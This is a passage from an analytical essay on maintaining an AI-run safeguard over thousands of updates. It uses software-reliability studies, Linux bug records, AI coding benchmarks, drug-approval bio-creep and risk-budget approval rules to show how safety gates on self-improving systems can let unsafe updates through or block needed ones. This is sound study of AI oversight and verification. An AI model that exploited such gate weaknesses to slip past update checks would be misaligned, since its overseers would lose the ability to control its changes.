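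They also think perfection can be easier to believe in than a tiny failure rate. Someone who claims a failure rate of one in a billion concedes that the system probably has faults, then asks others to trust a very small number. A claim of perfection can rest on a design so simple that its makers had a real chance of getting it right.

The difference affects how to read the miss rate of 1 in 1,000 in the running example. It could mean that each flaw has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of going undetected, in which case the total risk approaches 100% in the long run. Or it could mean there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the verification method catches no flaws, and that otherwise it catches all of them. For the first update, q is 1 in a million in both cases, but in the second case the total risk never exceeds 0.1%.

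Evidence that a system is perfect is hard to get. Zhao and colleagues ask how much an assessor should learn from a long run without failures. Suppose the assessor starts out 50% confident that the system is perfect and sees a 1% chance that it fails more than once in 1,000 uses. If the assessor states no other beliefs, the most cautious conclusion is that no run of successes, however long, can raise that confidence above 50.5%. No test can distinguish a perfect system from one that fails so rarely that nobody would ever see it fail.

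The assessor can reach higher confidence by adding an assumption about which failure rates are plausible. If the assessor's beliefs about an imperfect system's failure rate follow a smooth curve with a single peak, 10,000 successes raise the confidence to 78% and 100,000 raise it to 96%. By the same formula, 5,000 safe updates would raise it to about 70%. That evidence would help whoever is in charge at the end of the 10,000 years, but the founders need it at the start.

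The founders of a safeguard could look for evidence in other systems. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) considers a developer whose earlier products, similar to the new one and built by the same process, have all run for a long time without failing. The founders could try the same argument with AI systems that had already been updated many times without failing. But the record would be short compared with 10,000 years, and few of those systems would have faced opponents as motivated as the safeguard's.

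The claim also has to cover much more for a safeguard than for a reactor's shut-down system. A program can be called perfect only for a particular environment, and each update creates a new program, often because the environment has changed. The founders would need to be confident that every program the process ever approves will be good enough for the world in which it runs. An AI able to enforce a weapons ban is probably too complex to justify that confidence. The part that checks its updates might be simple enough, if the founders could keep it small and never had to change it.

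## Whether repairs remove more flaws than they add

The Goel–Okumoto model assumes that every repair removes a flaw and adds none, which keeps the total risk bounded. Real repairs sometimes fail to remove the flaw, or remove it and add another. A safeguard's maintainers will make repairs for thousands of years, so it matters whether the number of flaws shrinks, levels off or keeps growing.

### How one repair leads to another

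Let r, the *reinjection ratio*, be the average number of new flaws that a repair adds. A repair that leaves the old flaw in place counts as adding one, because the safeguard ends up with as many flaws as before. If a safeguard starts with N flaws and its maintainers eventually find them all, they make N repairs, which add rN flaws. Repairing those adds r²N more, and so on. If r is below 1, the expected number of flaws in all is

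N × (1 + r + r² + …) = N/(1 − r)

Suppose each repair removes one flaw and adds an average of r new ones. If r is 0.2, fixing 100 flaws and all the new ones that follow takes 125 repairs on average, and if r is 0.9, it takes 1,000. If r is 1, the average repair replaces one flaw with another, and the expected number of repairs is infinite. Above 1, each round of repairs tends to be larger than the one before, and the maintainers would do less harm by stopping.

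### Where the number of flaws settles

Other updates bring in flaws too. Suppose that each update adds g new flaws on average, apart from those that repairs cause, and that maintainers find and fix each existing flaw with probability f per update. If the safeguard has S latent flaws, the maintainers fix fS of them and add rfS, so the stock loses f(1 − r)S and gains g. It stops changing when the loss equals the gain, which happens at

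S = g/(f(1 − r))

If g = 0.1 (one new flaw every ten updates), f = 0.05 and r = 0.2, the number of flaws settles at 0.1/(0.05 × 0.8) = 2.5. A safeguard that starts with 20 flaws gets halfway to that level in 17 updates, or 34 years, and has fewer than three flaws after two centuries. A safeguard that starts with no flaws rises to the same level.

| Reinjection ratio (r) | Repairs that 100 initial flaws lead to | Settled stock (g = 0.1, f = 0.05) |
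|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 0.07 | 108 | 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 125 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

When r is small, the stock of flaws depends much more on f, the rate at which the maintainers find flaws, than on r. Doubling r from 0.07 to 0.14 raises the stock by 8%, while halving f doubles it.

The formula assumes that the maintainers fix more flaws when there are more to find. But they may have time or parts for only c repairs per update, however many flaws they know about. Their repairs then remove at most c(1 − r) flaws per update, and if g is larger than that, the stock of flaws grows without limit. With the numbers above, they must be able to make more than one repair every eight updates to prevent this.

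### Why a bounded stock still means an unbounded risk

A safeguard that never has more than a few flaws at once is not necessarily safe for ever, because new flaws keep replacing old ones. In the example, each update adds an average of 0.125 flaws, 0.1 from ordinary changes and 0.025 from repairs. Each flaw lasts 20 updates on average, or 40 years, and about 625 come and go over 10,000 years.

Suppose each latent flaw has a 1 in a million chance of causing final failure between one update and the next. If the stock stays at 2.5 such flaws, q stays at 2.5 in a million. The cumulative failure probability is then 1.2% over 10,000 years and 71% over a million years, and approaches 100% after that.

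Quicker detection helps, particularly if the safeguard can return to an earlier version, but it cannot keep the total risk bounded. Even if the maintainers found every flaw by the next update, so that f was 1, the stock would settle at 0.125 flaws. The risk over a million years would drop to about 6%, but over longer periods it would still approach 100%. For the total to stay bounded, either the updates must introduce fewer and fewer flaws, or the flaws must become less and less dangerous.

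### How often repairs go wrong

Measurements of ordinary software put r well below 1. *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) quotes Capers Jones, a writer on software quality, who estimates that about 7% of repairs contain a new defect, and that the share has passed 20% in very complex, badly structured programs. Jones's numbers warrant some caution, since *Facts and Figures in Software Engineering Research (Part 2)* points out that no figure in one of Jones's tables changed over 13 years.

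The rates are higher for operating systems. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) sampled fixes for bugs that had already reached users of Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were wrong and caused users trouble. For concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of simultaneous operations, the figure was 39%. Unfamiliarity with the code seems to have been part of the reason, since 27% of the wrong fixes came from developers who had never touched the files before. A safeguard's maintainers would often be in that position, because whoever wrote a component may have left centuries earlier. AI maintainers could do better if they remember the code for longer than human teams do.

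Another way to estimate r is to measure the share of bugs that came from earlier repairs. In the model, that share equals r if the maintainers eventually fix everything. In *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?*, Gu, Barr and colleagues found that bad fixes made up as much as 9% of all bugs in three open-source projects, Ant, AspectJ and Rhino.

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has records detailed enough to trace one bad repair to the next. In *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2019) collected 1,579 regressions, which are bugs that break something that used to work, from 57 versions of the kernel, and traced the changes that caused and fixed them. Of the 1,542 fixing changes, 60 (about 4%) also caused another regression in the collection. These produced 100 chains of bugs, some overlapping. Ninety-five chains stopped at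 the second bug and five reached a third.

In one of the longer chains, a change meant to set up a table in graphics memory made some machines crash. The fix restricted the table to a valid range but misjudged its size on an older Intel chip. The next fix corrected that but caused a third bug. During this work, the driver's main developer wrote of wanting to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix". It took 290 days to fix all three bugs.

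About 86% of the bugs on these chains were in device drivers and other code that deals directly with hardware or power. Xiao and colleagues explain that developers can hardly test a change on every machine that will run it. This is a problem for a safeguard, which has to keep adapting old software to new hardware. Some chains also developed slowly, and in 13 of them the last bug appeared at least four major versions after the first.

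Even at the worst of these rates, 39%, fixing N flaws takes only about 1.6N repairs, so by count, repairs of ordinary software remove more flaws than they add. But the counts treat all flaws alike, so a repair that removes a minor flaw and adds a disastrous one counts as no net change. They also leave out bad repairs that nobody has noticed yet.

### How long flaws stay hidden

In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, Qu (2026) measured how long 125,183 bugs in the Linux kernel lasted, from the change that introduced each one to the change that fixed it. The average was 2.1 years and the median 0.7 years, but 13.5% of the bugs lasted more than five years and 4.2% more than ten. Race conditions lasted 5.1 years on average.

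One bug that lasted 19 years began as a repair. In August 2006 a developer removed a line to stop part of the kernel's network code from locking up. Without that line, the kernel could count the same connection twice and never free its memory. To trigger the bug reliably, somebody had to run a particular test in a loop for about 20 minutes, and according to Qu nobody did so until 2025.

A new kernel comes out roughly every 80 days, so a lifetime of 2.1 years gives an f of about 0.1 per release, twice the value in the example. Measured per year, the kernel's flaws are found about 20 times as fast as the safeguard's. That difference is plausible because the kernel has an enormous number of users who can run into its bugs, while a weapon ban might have only a few working copies.

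Qu also reports that people found 69% of the bugs introduced in 2022 within a year, up from 0% of those introduced in 2010. Qu considers this real progress, but at least some of the increase comes from how the bugs were recorded and counted. The data come from tags in which developers name the change that caused a bug. *Bugs and fixes in the kernel history* (Corbet, 2022) dates the present form of the tag to October 2013, so any fix made within a year of a 2010 bug came before it. The 2022 figure is a share of the bugs found so far, and it will fall as people find the rest.

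Corbet used the same tags to ask whether the kernel's developers fix more bugs than they introduce. The number introduced seems to have levelled out at 1,200 to 1,400 per release. Since about version 5.1, developers have apparently fixed more than that, though Corbet warns that the count of bugs introduced in recent releases is bound to rise and that developers have become more careful about tagging. If developers introduce 1,300 bugs per release and each lasts about ten releases, the kernel contains some 13,000 latent bugs at any time. Some are very old, and by December 2022 developers had made 355 fixes to code from before April 2005.

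The model's greatest simplification is giving every flaw the same f. If every flaw in the Linux kernel had the same f, fixes to any one release would soon become rare. *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel* covers 90,760 fixes and reports that 58% of those made after a release come more than 200 days after it. Beyond 200 days, the total number of fixes to a release grows roughly with the cube root of its age, so it doubles when the release becomes eight times as old. A cube root has no upper limit, although some of the late discoveries might be due to a growing number of users or new ways of using the software.

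Flaws that are hard to find can make up most of the stock even if they are rare. Suppose that nine new flaws in ten have an f of 0.1 and the tenth has an f of 0.001. With g and r as before, the stock settles at about 13.6 flaws instead of 2.5, and 12.5 of them are hard to find. The stock takes thousands of years to reach that level, so a safeguard could look healthy for its first few centuries while these flaws build up. If 1% of new flaws were impossible to find, the stock would never settle, because about six such flaws would accumulate every 10,000 years.

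### When a rare flaw is better left alone

Few studies of software faults record how much people used the software. Derek Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, names a 1984 study by Adams as one of the exceptions. Usage data was available because IBM charged its customers by machine use. Adams studied faults in IBM's mainframe operating systems and whether customers should install fixes in advance or wait until a fault caused them trouble. A fairly small number of faults, which came to light early, caused most of the trouble. After the software had seen some hundreds of months of use, the typical customer did better to wait before fixing most of the remaining faults, because fixes sometimes contain faults of their own.

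In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species, and the limits of software*, Brady, Anderson and Ball explain why large programs end up with so many rare faults. Testing finds the frequent faults first, and the rest vary so much in frequency that the failure rate falls only in proportion to 1/t, much as in Bishop and Bloomfield's worst case. Brady and colleagues also prove that debugging removes the minimum number of faults needed for the program to pass its tests. They cite Adams for an equation in which each repair removes 0.85 of a fault on average, so r is 0.15.

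Adams's advice depends on how long the software has to last. Suppose maintainers know of a flaw that causes trouble once in 1,000 years on average. They can fix it, but the fix has a 7% chance of adding a flaw that causes trouble once in ten years. The table shows the chance of at least one incident if they fix the flaw and if they leave it.

| Remaining life | Leave the flaw | Fix the flaw |
|---|---|---|
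| 10 years | 1.0% | 4.4% |
| 73 years | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 1,000 years | 63% | 7.0% |
| 10,000 years | almost 100% | 7.0% |

The fix is clearly worthwhile for a safeguard with thousands of years left to run, especially if the incident would be a final failure, but not for IBM's customers, who would replace the machine within a decade or so. Leaving the flaw alone makes sense only near the end of the safeguard's life, or if the maintainers expect to replace the whole component soon. They might also delay the fix for a few years to test it better, since the flaw has only a 1% chance of causing an incident in a decade.

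### How few flaws can be final

None of these studies counted anything like a final failure, and the rate of ordinary bugs is weak evidence about the few bugs that might end a safeguard's protection.

The safeguard in the example has about 625 flaws over 10,000 years. To keep the risk from them to 0.5%, no more than about 1 flaw in 125,000 can be final. Qu collected about 125,000 bugs from 20 years of kernel development, and none of them ended Linux. But if 2 in 125,000 were final, a collection of that size would have a 13% chance of containing none. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 125,000, engineers would need a record of about 375,000 flaws without a final failure, three times as many as Qu collected.

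A longer record of repairs to software like Linux would still be the wrong evidence. Linux keeps working despite its bugs because thousands of people can repair it from outside, using other machines. There may be nobody who can do that for a safeguard that controls its own hardware and can defend it by force. People building a banned weapon would also look for flaws that let them finish it undetected, and would have no reason to report them.

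### Updates that AI writes

An AI-run safeguard would probably write most of its own updates, and the direct evidence on how AI-written code holds up over many changes covers short periods. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 36 programming problems, divided into 196 steps. At each step, the AI had to extend its own earlier code to meet new requirements, without seeing the tests. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files and later adds five more programming languages. An AI that wrote its first version for Python alone had to rework it repeatedly.

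The best model, OpenAI's GPT 5.5, passed all the tests of the new requirements at 28.1% of the steps, and passed every test, including those from earlier steps, at 14.8%. So at nearly half of the steps where the new work was right, some earlier requirement was unmet. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores are probably out of date. Orlanski and colleagues also cite EvoClaw, a benchmark that chains 98 steps, where pass rates fell from 80% to 38%.

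The more important result for a long-lived system is that the structure of the AI-written code usually got worse. Orlanski and colleagues define *erosion* as the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most tangled functions. Erosion rose in 77% of the AI runs, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 human-written repositories, where it rose about a fifth as fast per step. The comparison is uneven because each step of the benchmark adds a whole feature to a very young program, while many of the human projects were long established. Instructions to write cleaner code lowered erosion at the start but usually did not stop it from growing. With GPT 5.4, however, the code improved from the first step to the last, so the decline is not inevitable.

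Erosion could change the parameters of the stock model, even though it is not itself a flaw. If it raised r from 7% to 20%, the rates Capers Jones gives for ordinary and badly structured programs, the stock would grow by 16%. If tangled code also made flaws twice as hard to find, the stock would more than double. Over thousands of updates, r could in principle pass 1. To prevent that, the AI would have to rewrite components before they became too tangled to repair, and each rewrite would add new flaws.

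Evidence from one software company is more encouraging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, code changes per active developer rose from 21 to 44 a month, and by the end the company attributed about 90% of all changes to AI. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise.

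The firm's total output roughly tripled, so if the share of flawed changes stayed the same, about three times as many flaws arrived each month. The number of latent flaws would then triple too, unless the developers also found flaws three times as fast. The number of people reviewing code grew by only half. The share of changes that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%.

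Reversals are also a crude measure, and He and colleagues warn that counting them misses defects, incidents and code that has become harder to maintain. They found no sign that developers were especially likely to open a bug fix within 7 or 14 days of an AI-written change, but half of all bugs in the Linux kernel take more than eight months to be found. The study also doesn't cover updates that retrain an AI and might weaken its safety rules.

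Bug fixes per developer at the firm grew an estimated 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes. Without the firm's records of reported problems, He and colleagues could not tell whether the developers were fixing old flaws or new ones that AI had introduced.

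## Testing and approving a long series of updates

Before a safeguard installs an update, somebody has to decide whether the update is safe enough. They usually rely on tests, which work well for a handful of updates. Over thousands of updates, the tests have to show that each one has a much smaller chance of introducing an error, and the approval rule must not become so strict that it rejects repairs the safeguard needs.

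### What failure-free tests can show

Let ε be the chance that an updated safeguard fails in a randomly chosen situation. If the tests are independent and are a fair sample of the situations it will face, it passes n of them with probability (1 − ε)^n, the formula from which Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, also start. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below ε, engineers need enough tests that a system failing at that rate would pass them all only 5% of the time. That number is

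n ≈ 3/ε

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in a million therefore takes about 3 million tests without a failure. At one test per second, the tests take about 35 days, which fits easily into the two years between updates.

Making the tests a fair sample is harder. A test of the weapon ban might simulate an attempt to build the weapon without the inspectors noticing, but engineers can only simulate methods they have thought of. If a version fails a test, engineers will fix the flaw, and the new version will have no record. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, accepts past use as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. Salako and colleagues partly sympathize with those who find this too strict, since small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability. But it is hard to say how strongly the old evidence supports the changed system.

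If an assessor starts with no view about a safeguard's failure rate, and the safeguard gets through a two-year trial without failing, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives it only an even chance of getting through the next two years. Littlewood and Wright (1996), in *Reliability Prediction of a Software Product Using Testing Data from other Products*, point out that this is the most favourable case, and that better statistics would not help much because there is so little evidence compared with the claim. To bring the chance of failure in those next two years down to 1 in a million, the trial would have to last about 2 million years without a failure, or a million copies would each have to run for two years without one.

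### What a new version inherits from the old one

At each of 5,000 updates, engineers would want to use the record of earlier versions as evidence about the new one. Littlewood and Wright asked how much a good record with earlier products should raise confidence in a new one. They treated each product's failure chance as a separate draw from the same unknown distribution, and found that even excellent records raise confidence only modestly. An assessor has to see many products to learn how much their failure chances vary, and most assessors have plenty of data on only a few. After thousands of years, a safeguard's engineers would have thousands of past versions to compare, but the early engineers would have only a handful.

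The argument is stronger if the new version replaces an old one in the same job and engineers have reason to think it is better. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out what this belief is worth. Let c be the assessor's confidence that the new version fails no more often than the old one, and let A be the old version's failure chance per use. If the assessor knows A and nothing else, the expected failure chance of the new version could be as high as

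1 − c(1 − A)

If A is 1 in 1,000 and c is 99%, the new version's worst-case failure chance is 1.1%, eleven times the old version's. This would happen if the remaining 1% of doubt were entirely about whether the new version fails every time.

Salako and colleagues suggest basing that doubt on how often similar changes have made systems worse. Capers Jones estimates that 7% of repairs contain a new defect, which would put c at around 93%, or somewhat higher because a repair with a defect can still be an improvement overall.

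Tests quickly rule out very bad versions. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the assessor is 99% sure that the old version fails less than once in 1,000 uses and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the new version's expected chance of failure is 11% in the worst case. The table shows how this figure changes as the new version passes tests, and what difference it makes if the assessor also thinks there is a 50% chance that the old version never fails.

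| Tests passed | Worst case | Worst case if the old version may be perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51% | 0.47% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.036% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% | 0.0037% |

In the middle column, no number of tests brings the figure below 0.1%. The assessor has said only that the old version is probably better than 1 in 1,000, so both versions could be barely better than that. This limit disappears if the assessor's beliefs imply some chance that both versions are perfect, but that is hard to support for a complex AI.

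Littlewood and colleagues also warn against reusing all beliefs about the old version's failure rate as the starting point for the new version, even when the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse. The results are too optimistic, because an improvement can turn a flaw that tests would have caught into a rarer one that goes undetected. In one of their examples, after 100,000 successful tests, the cautious figure for the expected chance of failure is about three times the figure obtained by reusing the old beliefs.

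Confidence that every version is no worse than the last also falls over a long series of updates. If each update independently has a 99.9% chance of not making the safeguard worse, the chance that none of 5,000 updates makes it worse is 0.7%.

### Small declines that add up

Drug regulators already know this problem, which statisticians call *bio-creep*. A company can win approval for a new drug by showing that it is worse than an existing one by no more than a small margin. If each new drug is compared only with the one before, each can be a little less effective than its predecessor, and the last may be much worse than the first.

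The loss from each update can be too small to notice. Suppose each update to the weapon ban makes it miss 1 in 10,000 of the secret workshops that the previous version would have found. After 5,000 updates, it finds 61% of the workshops that the original version would have found. If the original version found 99% of workshops, engineers would need about 17 million trials of each version to have a 90% chance of noticing the loss from one update, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

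*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied bio-creep in software that diagnoses patients. The US Food and Drug Administration had proposed letting manufacturers update such software under rules agreed in advance, without a new review each time. Feng and colleagues simulated several possible rules. Most of them approve an update if it improves either sensitivity (the share of ill patients the software identifies) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), as long as the other falls by no more than 5 percentage points.

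In the first simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one update to the next. Every update could pass, but every two consecutive updates left both measures lower. In the second simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table shows the average sensitivity at the end.

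| Approval rule | Steady decline | Ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, and limit errors | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update with the latest version allowed about nine updates in the first simulation, and sensitivity fell by 7 points. Comparing with the original prevented most of that loss but did badly in the second simulation, where it approved about 42 updates. Once the software had improved, a version much worse than the current one could still beat the weak original. The last rule, which did well in both simulations, caps the expected number of bad approvals. An approval counts as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any previously approved version.

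Because of that protection, the last rule was slower to adopt updates when every proposal was a large improvement. Its sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the run, compared with 77.1% for the rule that looked only at the latest version. The last rule also failed in a simulation where the relative quality of the models kept changing. Each proposed model was worse on average but looked better at certain times, and the rule approved some of them. Average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% with no updates. A safeguard would often face similar changes, since one reason for updating it is that the threats have changed.

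The cap on errors also covers only a limited period. Feng and colleagues allowed an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any 15 rounds, or about 67 over 5,000 rounds. They acknowledge that their rules cannot control errors indefinitely without becoming much less useful, and suggest a full review by human experts every couple of years. This is reasonable for medical software, which a later version can replace. But if a single bad approval can cause final failure, the cap has to cover the safeguard's whole life.

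### Dividing a risk budget among updates

A *risk budget* does this by fixing the total permitted probability of error in advance. One common way to divide a budget of d gives update k the share

d/[k(k + 1)]

The shares are d/2, d/6, d/12 and so on. Because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the shares of the first n updates add up to d × (1 − 1/(n + 1)), which never exceeds d. The rule therefore meets the finite-sum condition for bounded risk, provided every update stays within its share.

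With d at 1%, the first update can have at most a 1 in 200 chance of ending the protection, and update 5,000 can have at most a 1 in 2.5 billion chance. The running example, where q stays at 1 in a million, would exceed this limit from the 100th update onwards. If engineers trust the figure of 1 in 1,000 for the chance of a flaw, verification at update 5,000 can miss at most 1 flaw in 2.5 million. If they assume nothing about that chance, it can miss at most 1 in 2.5 billion.

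The cost of staying within the shares depends on how a flaw shows itself. Some flaws have a steady, visible effect, such as making the safeguard a little worse at every inspection. Engineers can compare the old and new versions on the same tasks and approve the update only if it scores clearly better on average. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, give a sufficient number of comparisons for such a test. If each score lies between 0 and 1, a good update improves the average by μ, and the test may wrongly reject a good update with probability b, then anything above

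(2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/b))²

is enough, where α is the permitted chance of approving an update that brings no improvement. The share α shrinks as k grows, but only its logarithm enters the formula.

Other flaws do nothing until a rare trigger appears. Suppose each test simulates an update's full two years of service, so that the failure rate in tests equals the update's chance of failing in service. Showing that this chance is below α takes about 3/α tests, so the number of tests grows in proportion to 1/α rather than logarithmically. The table compares the two kinds of flaw, with d at 1%, μ at 0.1 and b at 5%.

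| Update | Share of the budget | Comparisons for a visible effect | Tests for a rare trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 200 | 3,300 | 600 |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 5,900 | 3 million |
| 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 billion | 8,100 | 7.5 billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 trillion | 11,000 | 300 trillion |

Update 5,000 needs two and a half times as much evidence as the first update for visible effects, but more than 12 million times as much for rare triggers. Even then, the tests give only 95% confidence, so 5% of updates exactly at the limit would pass.

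A stated time horizon makes the job much easier. If the founders care only about the first 10,000 years, they can give each of the 5,000 updates an equal share of the 1%, or 1 in 500,000. Each update then needs about 1.5 million tests, and every update in the running example stays within its share.

Billions of tests may not be out of reach for an advanced AI. If each simulation took one second, about 120 machines could run 7.5 billion of them in two years. But a one-second simulation of two years of worldwide inspections would leave out a great deal, possibly including the trigger. Random tests are also a poor measure of the risk from an opponent who is looking for the trigger. Someone who finds it can use it every time, so a flaw that appears in one random test in a billion could still make the safeguard fail almost every time that person attacks.

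### A trial of budgeted approval

Wu and colleagues tested a risk budget on a program that changes itself. They started from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are very hard to find for systems that learn from noisy data, so Wu and colleagues accepted statistical evidence instead.

The procedure freezes the proposed version, reserves a share of the budget for it and then collects fresh evidence. Every attempt uses up its share, even if it fails, and a restart must not reset the count. Suppose the test at attempt k has a probability of at most αₖ of approving a change that brings no improvement, whatever happened earlier. Then the chance of ever approving such a change is at most α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …, which the budget keeps below d. This is the *union bound*, and it holds even if the errors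 are related. The guarantee requires that the system cannot alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of the remaining budget.

The experiment in the current version of the paper uses a small program that estimates the areas under 36 curves by dividing each area into strips. The program's score is the share of areas it estimates accurately enough. Each proposal changes the number of strips, which can range from 8 to 64. Because there are so few settings, Wu and colleagues could calculate exactly whether each change was an improvement. They ran 2,000 trajectories of 40 rounds for each approval rule.

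In 76.5% of trajectories, a quick screening on eight problems accepted at least one change that brought no improvement, and all of those trajectories included a change for the worse. No trajectory included a change for the worse when the budgeted test was used. The budgeted test reached a final score of 77.7%, compared with 75.8% for screening alone, and used about 8.9 times as many evaluations.

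But an ordinary test with a fixed 5% error limit on every attempt also accepted no bad change in any trajectory. It reached the same score to within 0.02 percentage points and needed slightly fewer evaluations. In this workload, the gain came from testing properly before approval, and the budget added no measurable benefit. When Wu and colleagues required greater accuracy from the program, even the quick screening made no errors, and the budgeted test needed about three times as many evaluations for the same result.

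The budget did reduce bad approvals in a second, artificial setting with weaker signals. With the budget, 0.15% to 0.20% of trajectories included a bad approval, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% with the fixed limit. But nearly all the bad approvals it prevented were of changes that had no effect, and the program with the budget ended with a lower score because it also rejected more real improvements.

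This loss of power grows with every attempt. In one calculation, each test result is +1 or −1, a real improvement shifts the average by 0.1, and the test can use at most 512 results. With a fixed 5% error limit, the test accepts the improvement 28.7% of the time. Under the budget, that falls to 4.6% at attempt 10 and 1.0% at attempt 40. A better test would not solve the problem, because no test with the same error limit and number of results could accept the improvement more than 14.6% of the time at attempt 10.

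Wu and colleagues prove more generally that, for this kind of test, the expected number of approvals over all time is finite if the error shares have a finite sum and there is a limit on how strongly the evidence from any one attempt can favour an update. A safeguard with such a rule would eventually stop updating and start to decay. To avoid that, engineers must keep increasing the evidence they collect per update, though the amount only has to grow slowly for flaws with a visible effect.

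The guarantee covers only the average score. Wu and colleagues state that it does not limit catastrophic losses in rare cases. A change that makes the weapon ban slightly better at routine inspections but adds a rare, disastrous flaw counts as an improvement on average, and the test would correctly approve it.

### Can an approval rule be strict and still let updates through?

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a system can keep improving for ever with bounded risk. Let vₙ be the miss rate at update n, and let sₙ be the chance that the rule accepts an update that is in fact safe. Scrivens requires that

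- v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + … is finite, so that the system has a chance of never accepting an unsafe update, and
- s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + … is infinite, so that it never stops accepting safe ones.

A rule that rejects everything meets the first condition and fails the second. Scrivens proves that no rule of the kind the paper calls a classifier can meet both if its miss rate falls like 1/nᵖ with p greater than 1.

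A classifier reduces each update to a short list of measurements and accepts those that fall in some region. The proof assumes that safe and unsafe updates overlap, so any region that contains some of the safe ones also contains some of the unsafe ones. Shrinking the region to keep out unsafe updates therefore keeps out safe ones too. In numbers,

sₙ ≤ C × vₙ^β

where C is a constant and β is less than 1. With enough overlap, β can be close enough to 1 that vₙ^β also has a finite sum, and then so does sₙ.

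Scrivens also calculates the most safe updates that a classifier can accept in a series of fixed length. Suppose that the scores of safe and unsafe updates follow bell curves whose averages are one standard deviation apart, and that the miss rates over a million updates add up to 1. The best policy gives each update a miss rate of 1 in a million. At that rate, the best classifier accepts 87 of every million safe updates, so at most 87 over the whole series. Scrivens gives 500,000 for a verifier, which corresponds to accepting half of all safe updates and no unsafe ones.

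The limit of 87 is stricter than it may appear, because the miss rate applies only to unsafe proposals. If 1 proposal in 1,000 is unsafe, miss rates that add up to 1 give a total risk of only 0.1%. Allowing a risk of 1% raises the limit to about 550, which is still far too low for a million updates.

The result depends heavily on how far apart the two averages are. The table applies the same formula to the running example's miss rate and to the miss rate that a 1% budget allows at update 5,000 if 1 proposal in 1,000 is flawed.

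| Distance between safe and unsafe updates (standard deviations) | Safe updates accepted, miss rate 1 in 1,000 | Safe updates accepted, miss rate 1 in 2.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.004% |
| 2 | 14% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 46% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 82% | 17% |
| 5 | 97% | 53% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 86% |

At a distance of one standard deviation, the running example's rule would accept about 1 safe update in 55. If engineers waited two years after each rejection for the next proposal, the safeguard would receive an update once every 109 years on average. At the decay rate assumed earlier, it would then have about a 42% chance of failing from decay alone within 10,000 years, compared with the 0.5% risk from updates that the rule was meant to control.

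Engineers can increase the distance by collecting more evidence. Averaging 25 independent tests, rather than relying on one, makes the distance five times as large. Scrivens's theorem assumes a limit on how well the measurements separate safe from unsafe updates, so it does not rule out an approval process that tests each update more thoroughly than the last. As with the risk budget, the extra testing takes little effort for visible flaws but a great deal for flaws with rare triggers.

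### Why the verifier does so much better

The two rules start with different information, so the contrast between 87 and 500,000 does not by itself show that verification is far superior to testing. The classifier works from a summary that has lost part of what distinguishes safe updates from unsafe ones. With every setting of the system and a perfect judge of safety, safe and unsafe updates would not overlap, since the same settings cannot be both. The verifier starts from a version already shown to be safe and is given how far the system can safely move from it.

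Scrivens's example is a program that steers a robot around obstacles. In a fixed list of scenarios, the original program keeps the robot at least a distance m from every obstacle. Suppose that changing the program's settings by an amount x moves the robot's path by at most L × x. Any change smaller than m/L is then safe in those scenarios, because the path moves by less than m. The verifier only has to measure the size of each change and accept those smaller than m/L, and it will never accept one that is unsafe in the listed scenarios. This guarantee does not cover other scenarios.

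*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tested 18 classifier set-ups on a robot controller with 240 settings, and all 18 failed. One that retrained every 50 steps rejected everything after step 42. Another learned its training examples perfectly but still let unsafe changes through. In three other simulated machines, safe and unsafe changes were less than a tenth of a standard deviation apart.

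These were hard conditions for the classifiers because Scrivens's changes were random and the classifiers had to judge them without running the robot. When Scrivens let three other safety methods run the full simulation before deciding, two of them accepted no unsafe changes, but each check took about 2,000 times as long as the verifier's. Slow checks would often be worth the time for a safeguard with two years between updates.

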